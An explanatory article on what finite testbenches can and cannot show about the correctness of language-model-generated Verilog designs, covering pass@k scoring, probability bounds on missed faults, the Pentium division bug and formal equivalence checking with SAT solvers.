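# What finite tests can and cannot show about the correctness of machine-generated hardware designs

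## How a generated circuit is tested, and what "correct" means

Engineers design a digital chip by describing its circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and a program called a synthesis tool turns the description into logic gates. Most of these descriptions are written at the register-transfer level (RTL), which means they describe the circuit's registers, small memories that hold its present state, and the logic that updates them at each tick of a clock. Over the past few years, researchers have used large language models to write RTL from a specification, usually a few paragraphs of English, and the models have become good at it. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) reports a system whose designs pass the official tests on 89 of 92 tasks from a benchmark written by experienced hardware engineers.

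In the official tests, a program called a testbench feeds the generated circuit a limited set of inputs and checks its outputs. The circuit could usually receive vastly more inputs than the testbench tries, so it isn't obvious how much a pass shows about the rest. Mistakes are also expensive, since a bug in a manufactured chip is much harder to fix than a bug in an app. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the possible losses from a design bug in the billions of dollars.

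### Circuits with and without memory

Some circuits have no memory. Their outputs depend only on the inputs present right now, and engineers call them combinational. Here is one that adds 1 to an 8-bit number:

```verilog
module add_one (input [7:0] a, output [7:0] y);
  assign y = a + 1;
endmodule
```

The `assign` line describes a permanent connection, so `y` changes whenever `a` changes. The value 255 wraps around to 0 because the result has only eight bits.

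A sequential circuit also has stored state, and its output can depend on that. This one counts:

```verilog
module counter (input clk, input reset, input en,
                output reg [7:0] count);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)   count <= 0;
    else if (en) count <= count + 1;
endmodule
```

The clock signal, `clk`, alternates between 0 and 1, and `posedge clk` means that the register changes only when the clock rises. If `en` is 1, the next value of `count` could be anything from 0 to 255, depending on what happened earlier. The `reset` input forces the register to a known starting value. Until `reset` is applied, the register holds an unpredictable value, which simulators write as X.

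Models mix up different kinds of reset. A synchronous reset, like the one above, takes effect at the next clock edge, while an asynchronous one takes effect immediately. *Revisiting VerilogEval* (Pinckney, Batten and colleagues, 2024) includes a separate category in its automatic classification of failures for resets that should be synchronous but aren't.

A test for a combinational circuit is a single assignment of values to the inputs, called a test vector. A sequential circuit needs a sequence of vectors, normally beginning with a reset, because the same vector can expose a bug in one state but not in another.

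### A testbench run, step by step

The usual way of testing model-written RTL goes back to *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA. It uses 156 exercises from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog, and a procedure modelled on HumanEval, a popular benchmark for Python code. Smaller collections of Verilog tasks already existed, one with 17 designs and one with 30, but *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) describes VerilogEval's procedure as the standard for evaluation by simulation.

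One of the exercises, `vectorr`, is to reverse the bits in an 8-bit number. The model receives the English description and produces a design to be judged, called the candidate. The benchmark also contains a reference design, which its authors take to be correct (many papers call it the "golden" design). The reference for `vectorr` is one line long.

The candidate, the reference and the testbench then go into Icarus Verilog, an open-source simulator. A candidate that doesn't compile fails here. Otherwise, the simulator runs it and the reference side by side on the same inputs. In a copy of the testbench on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, a block named `stimulus_gen` first applies nine values chosen by a person (0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 128, 192, 224 and 240). It then draws 200 random values, one at each rising or falling edge of a clock that the testbench runs for its own timing.

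The checker is the part of the testbench that determines whether an output is right. Here it compares the candidate's output with the reference's at every clock edge and counts the mismatches. Suppose a model generated a circuit that swaps the two halves of the number without reversing the bits within each half. Input 1 should give 128, but this candidate gives 16, so the checker records a mismatch at the first nonzero value. At the end, the testbench prints the number of mismatches and the number of samples, and the candidate passes if there are no mismatches.

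Liu and colleagues describe the general rule as comparing outputs at clock edges for sequential circuits and whenever an input changes for combinational ones. Some testbenches contain a list of expected values, or a short program that computes them, instead of a running reference. They still have a stimulus, a candidate, a source of right answers, a checker and a verdict.

VerilogEval's checker accepts any output from the candidate where the reference outputs X, but it counts an X from the candidate as a mismatch where the reference has a definite value. A benchmark author can therefore use X in the reference to mark cases where any output is correct. In one problem, a state machine numbers its six states with three bits, which leaves two of the eight codes unused. The reference outputs X for those two codes, so the checker accepts any output there.

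### Directed vectors, random vectors and seeds

Engineers call hand-picked test values directed vectors, and choose each one to exercise a specific case. Random vectors come from a random number generator and are meant to exercise cases the engineers didn't anticipate.

The mix varies a good deal from problem to problem. Liu and colleagues give a range of a few hundred clock cycles of random input for simple problems to several thousand for complex ones. Some of the original testbench files, which Hugging Face also hosts, go lower than that:

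| Problem | Task | Input bits | Directed part | Random part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ringer` | Choose a phone's ringer or its vibration motor | 2 | Counts through all four inputs, more than once | None |
| `vectorr` | Reverse 8 bits | 8 | 9 values | 200 draws |
| `mux2to1v` | Pass on one of two 100-bit numbers | 201 | One fixed pair of numbers, selector toggled 6 times | 100 draws |
| `shift18` | 64-bit shift register | 68, plus 64 stored bits | Two short shifting sequences | 4,000 draws |

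The `ringer` testbench tries every possible input. The multiplexer, `mux2to1v`, has $2^{201}$ possible inputs, or about $3 \times 10^{60}$, and its testbench tries 100 of them, chosen at random. The shift register responds to only about 2,000 of the 4,000 inputs drawn for it, because the testbench draws new inputs at both clock edges and the register responds only to rising edges.

Some inputs in a random test can be more likely than others. In `shift18`, the signal that loads a new number into the register is on in one draw out of 32, because a register that reloaded every other cycle would hardly ever shift. Engineers call this constrained random testing. A person uses judgment to set the probabilities and limits, and the generator draws inputs within them.

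The random number generator starts from a number called the seed and computes each value from the one before, so the same seed gives the same sequence, as Doulos' *Random Stability in SystemVerilog* explains. Verification engineers want this so that they can replay a failing test after fixing the bug. VerilogEval's testbenches don't set a seed, so the simulator uses its default. In practice, each candidate for a problem is tested on the same inputs every run, which Collini and colleagues call a fixed set of test vectors, so rerunning the testbench adds no evidence unless someone changes the seed.

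### From verdicts to a score: pass@k

Language models usually give a different answer each time, so one verdict per problem is a noisy measure. Liu and colleagues adopted a metric from the Python benchmarks called pass@k: the probability that at least one of $k$ generated candidates passes the testbench. To estimate it, they generate $n$ candidates for a problem, with $n \ge k$, and count the number $c$ that pass. The estimate for that problem is

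$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ candidates out of $n$, so the ratio is the chance that $k$ candidates, picked at random from the $n$, all come from the $n-c$ failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of picking at least one that passed. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all its problems.

Say a model produces 20 candidates for a problem and 5 pass. Then pass@1 is $5/20$, or 25%, pass@5 is $1 - \binom{15}{5}/\binom{20}{5}$, or about 81%, and pass@10 is about 98%. Because the same model's score on the same problem varies this much with $k$, a score is hard to interpret without it. The original VerilogEval paper used 20 candidates and reported $k$ = 1, 5 and 10. For the second version, Pinckney and colleagues reported only pass@1, reasoning that someone using a coding assistant typically asks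 once.

Whatever the $k$, the number $c$ counts passes. If a testbench accepts a wrong design, the wrong design goes into $c$ with the others.

### The benchmarks in use now

*LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (Müller, Liu and Drechsler, 2026) compares four popular benchmarks for RTL design: VerilogEval v2, RTLLM 2.0, CVDP and ChipBench.

VerilogEval v2 keeps the 156 problems but requires the model to write a whole module from a specification, where the original gave it a partly written one to complete. RTLLM 2.0 has 50 designs. Yu and colleagues note that the best systems already pass more than 95% of the problems, which leaves both benchmarks little room to measure further progress. Researchers still report results on them. *RTLuminate* (2026), from November, uses VerilogEval v2 and a slightly later release of RTLLM.

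Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025) created *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP) in response to this saturation. They had about 35 hardware engineers write problems from scratch and kept 783. The tests, which are mostly Python scripts, and the reference are hidden from the model. In the CVDP paper, "testbench" means test code that the model may read or write, and "test harness" means the hidden test code, though other writers use the two terms interchangeably. In June 2025 the best model scored 34% pass@1 on the code-generation problems.

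ChipBench, from January 2026, has 44 longer modules, some taken from real open-source processors. Yu and colleagues built its framework directly on VerilogEval's, with hand-designed corner cases and over 1,000 random stimuli per problem. The best single models at the time scored 31% pass@1.

By November 2026, ChipArc had passed 89 of 92 problems on a subset of CVDP and an average of 38 of 43 on ChipBench. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because ChipArc keeps repairing a design against the official tests until it passes or the budget runs out. But when a system passes nearly everything, it has few passes left to gain, so the number of wrong designs among its passes matters much more by comparison.

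The problems have become harder, but the way of judging an answer has barely changed since 2023. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) describes the standard method, in which a model turns a specification into Verilog and is scored by pass@k against a testbench that is treated as ground truth. An exception is VeriThoughts, one of the benchmarks Collini and colleagues use, where a solver has to prove that the candidate matches the reference.

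### Three things people mean by "correct"

*Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) reports "functional correctness" for one method on four benchmarks, but uses the term in two senses. On VerilogEval, RTLLM and CVDP, a candidate is correct if it passes the official testbench. On ChipVerilog, it must also pass an equivalence check against the reference. Most readers presumably have a third meaning in mind, that the circuit does what the specification asks for.

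Passing the testbench means that the checker found no mismatch on the vectors it tried. The result applies to one candidate, one testbench and one seed. Wang and colleagues use "verified" to mean that the design passed the configured tests, and they state that this is not formal equivalence. They also cite the developers of HORIZON, another RTL-writing system, who warn that a pass may only mean that the design "satisfies the visible harness".

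**Being equivalent to the reference** is a statement about all inputs, and it has an exact definition. Take combinational circuits first. If $f_C(x)$ is the candidate's output on input $x$ and $f_R(x)$ is the reference's, the two are equivalent when

$$f_C(x) = f_R(x) \quad \text{for every permitted input } x.$$

Equivalent circuits can have completely different code. One VerilogEval problem is the function `(x ^ y) & x`, where `^` is exclusive-or. A candidate that computes `x & ~y` ("x and not y") is equivalent because both give 0, 0, 1 and 0 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11.

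For sequential circuits, start both designs from reset and feed them the same inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, one per clock cycle. Write $y_C(t)$ and $y_R(t)$ for their outputs at cycle $t$. The designs are equivalent when

$$y_C(t) = y_R(t) \quad \text{for every cycle } t \text{ and every permitted input sequence.}$$

This definition puts no requirement on the registers inside the circuit. Pinckney and colleagues include in their prompts an example circuit that outputs 1 after two consecutive 1s on its input, written as a machine with three named states. A candidate could instead store the last two input bits and output 1 when both are 1. It would have different registers and a different number of states, but it would still be equivalent. A candidate that starts over after each pair, so that a third 1 counts as the beginning of a new pair, is not equivalent. Its outputs match the reference on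 every sequence of one or two inputs, but on the input 1, 1, 1 the reference outputs 0, 1, 1 and this candidate outputs 0, 1, 0.

In both definitions, the word "permitted" excludes inputs that the surrounding system will never supply. The comparison similarly skips any output that the reference leaves as X. Benchmark authors differ in which inputs they permit. VerilogEval's state-machine testbenches switch reset on at random in the middle of a run, while the tool that Yu and colleagues built for testing software models of circuits holds reset on for the first 20 cycles and never turns it on again. A design that ignores reset once it is running could be equivalent to its reference if resets come only at the start, but not if they can come at any time.

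**Meeting the specification** means doing what the English text requires. The person who wanted the circuit cares about this, but it is the hardest of the three to define precisely because English is often ambiguous. When Liu and colleagues turned HDLBits exercises into plain text, they had to take particular care over which clock edge a circuit responds to, whether its reset is synchronous, and whether 1 or 0 activates the reset. A year later, Pinckney and colleagues revised the description or testbench of 14 of the 156 problems for clarity or consistency.

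The two-1s example has this trouble as well. Its description asks for a 1 whenever the input stream contains two consecutive 1s, and doesn't say whether a third 1 in a row completes another pair. The reference settles the question by counting overlapping pairs. Someone who read the sentence the other way would write the candidate that starts over, and could reasonably claim to have met the specification. (The VerilogEval problem about detecting the pattern 101 avoids the argument by stating that overlapping sequences count.)

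Specifications can also leave details open on purpose. If the number of clock cycles for a multiplication isn't specified, a design that takes three cycles and one that takes four can both be correct. But they are not equivalent by the definition above, since their outputs differ at particular cycles.

A candidate equivalent to the reference passes any testbench that applies only permitted inputs and compares outputs with that reference. It also meets the specification if the reference does, though references sometimes contain errors. Passing a testbench doesn't generally establish equivalence. It does so when the testbench tries every input, as it does for `ringer` with its four possible inputs, but only if the candidate has no memory. A model that omits one branch of an `if` can accidentally create a storage element, and then the order of the four inputs matters too.

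## What a passed test shows and what it does not

Except for tiny circuits like the phone ringer, almost every testbench leaves some inputs out, and a circuit can be wrong on those inputs and still pass. For circuits without memory, it's easy to count how many different circuits would pass.

### Counting the circuits that fit

The argument goes like this:

1. The testbench's verdict depends only on the candidate's outputs for the vectors in the test.
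2. Two candidates that give the same outputs on those vectors therefore get the same verdict.
3. For any input that the test leaves out, there is a circuit that matches the reference on every tested vector and differs from it on that input.
4. This circuit passes, because it is indistinguishable from the reference on the test, and it is wrong.

Step 3 holds because a circuit without memory amounts to a table with one row of outputs for each input, and engineers can build a circuit for any table. Here is the circuit that adds 1, with one row changed:

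```verilog
module add_one (input [7:0] a, output [7:0] y);
  assign y = (a == 77) ? 0 : a + 1;
endmodule
```

Input 77 should give 78, but gives 0. A testbench that never applies 77 will accept this circuit.

If a circuit has $n$ input bits and $m$ output bits, its table has $2^n$ rows of $m$ bits each. A pass on $N$ distinct vectors fixes $N$ of the rows and leaves $m(2^n - N)$ bits free. Each free bit could be 0 or 1, so the number of functions that agree with the reference on all the tested vectors is

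$$2^{\,m(2^n - N)}.$$

A circuit with 8 input bits and one output bit has 256 possible inputs. If it passes on 200 distinct vectors, 56 inputs remain untested, and $2^{56}$ functions (about 72 quadrillion) fit the results. Only one of them is the reference. Each further distinct vector halves the number, but even after 255 vectors two functions still fit, and one of them is wrong on the last input.

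The formula counts distinct vectors, but random vectors can repeat. If a fair random generator produced the 209 vectors in the `vectorr` testbench, it would leave about 113 of the 256 possible inputs untried, on average.

### When a test is a proof

If the test includes every input, the exponent in the formula is zero and only one function fits. For a combinational circuit, passing an exhaustive test therefore proves that the candidate is equivalent to the reference, as long as the candidate has no accidental memory.

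Testing every possible input works for small circuits. An adder for two 8-bit numbers has 16 input bits, so a full test needs 65,536 vectors, which a simulator can run quickly. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits and needs $2^{64}$ vectors, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. At a billion vectors a second, the test would take about 585 years.

Simulators are usually much slower than that on complicated arithmetic. Pouarz and Agrawal, in *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, put an exhaustive simulation of an operation on two 16-bit floating-point numbers at 150 days of processor time. (Floating point is a format for numbers with fractions, with some bits for the digits and some for the scale.) There are about 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit inputs, so their figure is around 330 pairs a second. At that speed, simulating all pairs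 of 32-bit inputs would take 1.8 billion years. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues point out in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that Intel's processors also have instructions that take two 80-bit numbers, which makes $2^{160}$ combinations for a single instruction.

### Stored state makes it worse

For a circuit with memory, trying every input once isn't enough, because the output also depends on what came before. Suppose a specification asks for a 32-bit count of clock ticks since the last reset, and a model writes this:

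```verilog
module ticks (input clk, input reset, output [31:0] count);
  reg [15:0] c;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) c <= 0;
    else       c <= c + 1;
  assign count = c;
endmodule
```

The counter's output has 32 bits, but the register that drives it has only 16. The count is right for the first 65,535 ticks after a reset. On the next tick it should be 65,536, but the register wraps around and the output is 0. A testbench that runs for a few thousand cycles, as the longer ones in VerilogEval typically do, ends before the error appears.

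Running the test longer may not help either. If the testbench turns reset on at random in one cycle out of 32, the count keeps going back to zero. The chance that a given stretch of 65,536 cycles contains no reset is below $10^{-900}$. An engineer who thought of this fault could easily test for it by leaving reset off for 65,536 cycles.

Circuits with memory have an equivalent of the exhaustive test, but it is infeasible in practice. If two designs differ, some input sequence exposes the difference without putting the pair into the same combination of states twice. Two 8-bit counters have 65,536 combinations, so testing every sequence of that length is enough. But with two input bits, `reset` and `en`, there are $4^{65536}$ such sequences, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

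Slow simulation also limits what chip companies can test. Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* describes how Intel tested that processor before manufacturing it. The simulated chip ran at 3 to 5 clock cycles a second on the Pentium III machines of the time. At 3 cycles a second, simulating one second of a 1 GHz processor would take more than ten years. Intel spread the work over several thousand computers, also used faster models of parts of the chip, and simulated 238 billion cycles in total. A real 1 GHz chip would run that many in 238 seconds, or about four minutes (Bentley gives two minutes). Simulation could not reveal a fault that needs ten minutes of uninterrupted running to appear unless someone deliberately started a simulation close to the fault.

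### How likely is a missed fault?

One objection to the counting argument is that nobody writes circuits by picking one of 72 quadrillion tables at random. Engineers and language models write short pieces of code that follow some rule. When they get the rule wrong, the circuit is usually wrong on many inputs, so a design that fails only on input 77 would be unusual.

I think the objection is right as far as it goes.

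 The counting argument establishes that a passing design can be wrong, and to go further we need to know how likely that is.

Suppose a candidate is wrong on a fraction $p$ of all inputs. One random vector misses the fault with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent random vectors all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^N.$$

For ordinary mistakes, the chance that every test misses the fault shrinks quickly as random tests are added. The faulty `vectorr` that only swaps the two halves of the number gives the right answer only when each half reads the same in both directions, which is true of 16 of the 256 inputs. Two random vectors both miss the fault with probability $1/256$.

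Rare faults are different:

| Fault | Fraction of inputs | Chance that 1,000 random vectors miss it | Vectors for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal circuit that only swaps halves | 15 in 16 | Practically zero | 2 |
| Wrong on one 8-bit value | 1 in 256 | 2% | 766 |
| Wrong on one pair of 8-bit numbers | 1 in 65,536 | 98.5% | About 196,000 |
| Wrong on one 32-bit value | 1 in 4.3 billion | 99.99998% | About 12.9 billion |

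If a fault affects only one value of a 32-bit input, 1,000 random vectors have about a 2.3 in 10 million chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three times as many random vectors as there are possible inputs. Testing every input once would take fewer vectors, and the result would be certain.

The same formula can be run backwards, to ask what a pass reveals about $p$. Suppose all $N$ vectors pass. The largest $p$ that would still give such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^N = 0.05$. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,

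$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} = \frac{2.996}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when a drug trial ends with no cases of a suspected side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants. If a circuit passes 1,000 independent random vectors, the rule puts $p$ below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

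The 95% means that a circuit wrong on more than 0.3% of inputs would pass a test like this less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the circuit is correct. A circuit with a 32-bit input could be within the 0.3% bound and still be wrong on nearly 13 million inputs.

How likely a passing design is to be correct also depends on which mistakes the designer tends to make. In an invented example, a model writes 100 designs with 32-bit inputs, of which 60 are correct, 35 are wrong on a tenth of all inputs, and 5 are wrong on a single value. A thousand random vectors will almost certainly reject all 35 of the badly wrong designs and accept the 5 that are wrong on a single value. Of the 65 designs that pass, 5 are wrong, or about 8%. Raising the number of vectors to a million would barely change this. Random testing is very good at rejecting designs that fail on many inputs, so most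 of the wrong designs that pass fail on only a few.

Both formulas require independent vectors. In a sequential circuit, the effect of each vector depends on the earlier ones, so the independent unit is a whole run starting from reset. The 4,000 draws in the `shift18` testbench are therefore one run. Strictly, a single passing run gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of bad runs, which is almost no information. In practice, a long run often visits the same states many times, and this can reasonably count as some evidence, but only if we assume that the candidate has no hidden state like the 16-bit register above.

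The probabilities are also averages over seeds. Under a fixed seed, a testbench either always catches a given fault or always misses it, but a wrong design can pass under one seed and fail under another.

### Random according to whom?

The fraction $p$ depends on how the testbench draws its inputs. Suppose the task is a circuit that compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs 1 when they are equal, and a model writes this:

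```verilog
module equal (input [31:0] a, input [31:0] b, output eq);
  assign eq = 0;
endmodule
```

A 32-bit equality comparator that always outputs 0 can pass a random test even though it ignores its inputs. If the testbench draws `a` and `b` independently and uniformly, they are equal on average only once in 4.3 billion draws, so the circuit will pass 1,000 random vectors with a probability of 99.99998%. The rule of three then correctly implies that the circuit is wrong on less than 0.3% of uniformly random pairs. But in actual use a comparator will presumably receive equal numbers fairly often, and this one will be wrong every time it does.

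An engineer who thinks of this can make `b` a copy of `a` in half of the draws, and ten vectors will then catch the fault with a probability of 99.9%. But a comparator that ignores the top bit of each number fails only when the two numbers differ in just that bit. Equal pairs never expose this fault, and uniformly random pairs expose it about once in 4.3 billion draws. To catch it, the engineer also has to think of testing pairs that differ in only one bit.

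Directed vectors have the same limitation. One well-chosen vector can be more useful than a billion random ones, but someone has to foresee the case it tests. Kaivola and colleagues describe how Intel's engineers try to get around this by listing all the interesting situations they can think of and using random inputs to reach them, hoping to also hit some they didn't think of. They say this works remarkably well in practice, though no amount of it gives certainty for a large arithmetic unit.

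### The Pentium division fault

The best-known example is Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993 with a fault that made it divide some pairs of numbers incorrectly. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, Gwennap's December 1994 article in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, estimated that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million of the faulty chips.

The Pentium did long division in base 4, finding one digit of the answer at each step. Unusually, the digits could be negative: −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If $p_k$ is the remainder at step $k$, $d$ is the divisor and $q_k$ is the chosen digit, the next remainder is

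$$p_{k+1} = 4(p_k - q_k d),$$

and the answer is $q_0 + q_1/4 + q_2/16 + \dots$ The method works as long as the remainder stays between $-\tfrac{8}{3}d$ and $\tfrac{8}{3}d$. To divide 1.875 by 1, for example, the chip could choose the digits 2, −1 and 2, which give $2 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac{2}{16} = 1.875$. The remainders along the way are 1.875, −0.5, 2 and finally 0.

More than one digit is often acceptable, so the chip didn't need the exact remainder. It used seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor to look up the digit in a table with 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0.

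The division method can't recover from an invalid digit of this sort, though many people believed it could correct its own mistakes (Edelman, 1997, *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*). Suppose the chip had used 0 instead of the last 2 in the example (its table was actually correct for a divisor of 1). The remainder would jump to 8, far outside the limit. The answer would be missing $\tfrac18$, and the later digits could add back only $\tfrac{1}{24}$, even if every one of them were 2.

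In Intel's report on the fault, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, Sharangpani and Barton (1994) blamed a script that had left the entries out when copying the table into the hardware. Shirriff (2024) read the table off the chip with a microscope and concluded in *Intel's $475 million error* that the cause was a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s should end. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that matches such a mistake. A copying error would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so his explanation seems better.

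Although 5 of the 2,048 entries were bad, the chip rarely failed. Intel put the failure rate at $1.14 \times 10^{-10}$, or about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers, and Gwennap reports that more than a trillion test cases agreed with this figure. Failures were rare because the chip hardly ever used the bad entries. Edelman proves that it could reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor had six 1s in a row in binary positions 5 to 10. About one random divisor in 200 has a suitable pattern, and even then nearly all dividends give correct results.

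### Why testing missed it

If one random division in nine billion fails, a test of 1,000 random divisions would catch the fault about once in nine million runs. A 95% chance of catching it requires about 26 billion divisions. Pratt (2005) reports in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* that each division took the Pentium 34 cycles. If Intel had used the entire simulation budget of the later Pentium 4 for random divisions, it would have completed about seven billion, with roughly a 55% chance of seeing at least one failure.

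A finished chip is much faster. Pratt calculates that nine billion divisions take a Pentium about 75 minutes. Intel's own testing found the fault in May or June 1994 (accounts differ), about a year after the chip went on sale. In October, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found it independently when his computer gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441. According to Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, Andreas Kaiser then tried about 25 billion random arguments on a Pentium and reported that just a few came out wrong. Intel's error rate for random pairs predicts about three.

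Directed tests could have caught the fault quickly. Coe, who designed arithmetic circuits at another company, inferred from the divider's wrong answers how it must work. In his example, dividing 4195835 by 3145727 and then multiplying the result by 3145727 should give 4195835, but the Pentium gave 4195579. Divisors just below 3 times a power of 2, such as this one ($3 \times 2^{20} - 1$) and Nicely's number, are especially likely to trigger the fault.

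But someone would have had to know to try such numbers. According to Pratt, an engineer who believes a table entry is unreachable won't write a test to reach it, so tests written by hand are likely to miss this kind of mistake. He thinks random tests have a better chance. Edelman mentions a test program by the mathematician William Kahan that chooses numbers on and near the boundaries between regions of the table. It would have been much more likely than uniform random testing to find the fault, but designing it requires knowing how the divider works.

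The Pentium also had a circuit for testing the table on each manufactured chip. It stepped through all 2,048 entries and computed a checksum, so it was exhaustive. Shirriff points out that it could not catch this error, because it compared the table with the values Intel had intended, and those were wrong.

### One fault, many failure rates

Once the fault was public, Intel and IBM disagreed about how often customers would encounter it. Intel assumed 1,000 divisions a day on random numbers and calculated one error every 27,000 years. (A rate of one error in nine billion divisions gives about 24,000 years. Intel's figure fits a rate of one in ten billion.) IBM, which sold a competing processor, assumed 4.2 million divisions a day and a failure rate of one in 100 million, and calculated one error every 24 days.

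The number of divisions explains part of the gap, and the rest comes from the choice of inputs. Gwennap reports estimates by Intel, IBM and Coe for different kinds of numbers, and Pratt measured the rate for small whole numbers with a millionth subtracted, such as 4.999999:

| Numbers divided | Failure rate | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1 in 9 billion | Intel |
| Decimals that IBM considered typical of spreadsheets | 1 in 100 million | IBM |
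| Divisors very slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | Coe |
| Whole numbers under 100, less a millionth | 1 in 400 | Pratt |

Pratt counted only errors of at least one part in a million, so his rate isn't quite comparable with the others. Still, the same five table entries cause errors more than 20 million times as often on his numbers as on random ones. A tester who had run a billion random divisions without an error could have used the rule of three to put the failure rate below three in a billion. That bound would have been correct for random pairs, but the rate for Pratt's pairs was nearly a million times higher.

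Gwennap considered IBM's rate an extreme upper bound, partly because most spreadsheet numbers are integers, and integers can't directly cause the error. Shirriff also finds IBM's choice of numbers contrived and mostly agrees with Intel that ordinary users had little to fear. Gwennap and Shirriff may well be right, but neither Intel nor IBM could settle the dispute by testing the chip, since it was about what people would use the chip for. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip and took a $475 million charge.

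### Intel turns to proof

Two years later, *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit* (Bryant, 1996) showed that a computer could have found the bad entries without trying any numbers. Bryant had a program check a single step of the divider, because a complete division was too big for the methods of the time. The program checked that, for every permitted remainder and divisor, the next remainder is correct and stays within the limit. If that holds for one step, it holds for all of them. The check succeeded with the right table and failed when he changed the five entries from 2 to 0, and it took about ten minutes on a 1990s workstation in both cases. Intel hadn't published the real circuit, so he reconstructed one based on Coe's model.

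Since the division fault, Intel has focused on formal verification of its arithmetic circuits, which means proving properties of their designs mathematically, according to a presentation by two of its engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). The company first applied formal verification to all the floating-point circuits of the Pentium Pro as a research project, then made it part of the normal development of the Pentium 4.

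On the Pentium 4, the proofs revealed over 100 bugs, and Bentley believes that Intel's other checks before manufacturing would have missed about 20 of them. One was in the multiplication instruction, which could round incorrectly for certain combinations of numbers when the processor was set to round up. Bentley puts the chance of hitting such a combination with random inputs at about 1 in $5 \times 10^{20}$. At a billion random multiplications a second, hitting one would take about 16,000 years on average. He writes that this bug, or a similar one in the addition instruction, could have led to another recall like the one in 1994.

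Proof can also be faster than simulation. Pouarz and Agrawal, who worked on Arm processors, proved a 32-bit floating-point adder correct against a reference in less than an hour, although it has far too many input pairs to simulate them all. Multiplication was harder, and they had to split the proof into smaller ones by hand.

By the time of the Core i7, Intel trusted formal verification enough to drop most of the usual simulation for the part of the processor that carries out calculations. Kaivola and colleagues report that the work took about twenty person-years and that three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any major part of the design. One escaped because the formal specification left open a condition that mattered, and another because the engineers hadn't yet done the proof for that piece of logic. The third was in the protocol between two parts of the chip,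 which the circuit implemented correctly.

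## Checking equivalence by proof

Intel's engineers put years of work into their proofs, but a program can often compare a small module with its reference automatically. It either proves that the two designs agree on every permitted input or finds one on which they differ, and it does so without trying inputs one at a time.

### Joining two circuits into one

The program first combines the candidate and the reference into a larger circuit called a miter. As Müller, Nadeem and Drechsler, in *Scalability Matters*, describe it, both designs receive the same inputs, and an exclusive-or gate compares each pair of matching outputs. The gate outputs 1 when the two differ. For the circuit that adds 1 to an 8-bit number, the miter looks like this:

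```verilog
module miter (input [7:0] a, output d);
  wire [7:0] y_ref, y_cand;
  reference r (.a(a), .y(y_ref));
  candidate c (.a(a), .y(y_cand));
  assign d = |(y_ref ^ y_cand);
endmodule
```

The `|` in the last line combines the eight comparisons, so `d` is 1 if any output bit differs. The two designs are equivalent if `d` is 0 for every input. The problem is now whether `d`, a single bit in a single circuit, can ever be 1.

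A SAT solver can answer this. It is a program that takes a logical formula and determines whether any choice of 0s and 1s for the variables makes the formula true. To turn the miter into a formula, the software gives every wire a variable and writes a few short conditions for each gate. An AND gate with inputs $p$ and $x$ and output $r$ becomes

$$(\lnot r \lor p) \land (\lnot r \lor x) \land (r \lor \lnot p \lor \lnot x).$$

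The first two conditions mean that $r$ can be 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the third means that $r$ must be 1 if they are. The formula grows with the number of gates, so it stays manageable even when there are far too many possible inputs to test. The formula's last condition is that $d$ equals 1. If the solver finds values that satisfy every condition, the input values among them are a counterexample. If no such values exist, the designs are equivalent.

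### A proof by hand

Take the VerilogEval function `(x ^ y) & x` as the reference and `x & ~y` as the candidate. Name the wires:

$$p = x \oplus y, \quad r = p \land x, \quad c = x \land \lnot y, \quad d = r \oplus c.$$

Here $r$ is the reference's output, $c$ is the candidate's, and $\oplus$ is exclusive-or. If $d = 1$, then $r$ and $c$ differ, which can happen in two ways:

1. Suppose $r = 1$ and $c = 0$. Since $r = 1$, both $p$ and $x$ are 1, and so $y$ must be 0. But $x = 1$ and $y = 0$ make $c = 1$, which is a contradiction.
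2. Suppose $r = 0$ and $c = 1$. Since $c = 1$, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0. That makes $p = 1$ and $r = 1$, which is also a contradiction.

So $d$ can't be 1, and the circuits are equivalent.

Now suppose the model omitted the final `& x` and wrote `x ^ y`, so that $c = p$. The first case is still impossible, because $r = 1$ needs $p = 1$ and $c = 0$ needs $p = 0$. In the second case, $c = 1$ makes $p = 1$, so $r = 0$ requires $x = 0$, which makes $y = 1$ without contradiction. On the input $x = 0$, $y = 1$, the reference gives 0 and the candidate gives 1, which anyone can confirm by simulating that one vector.

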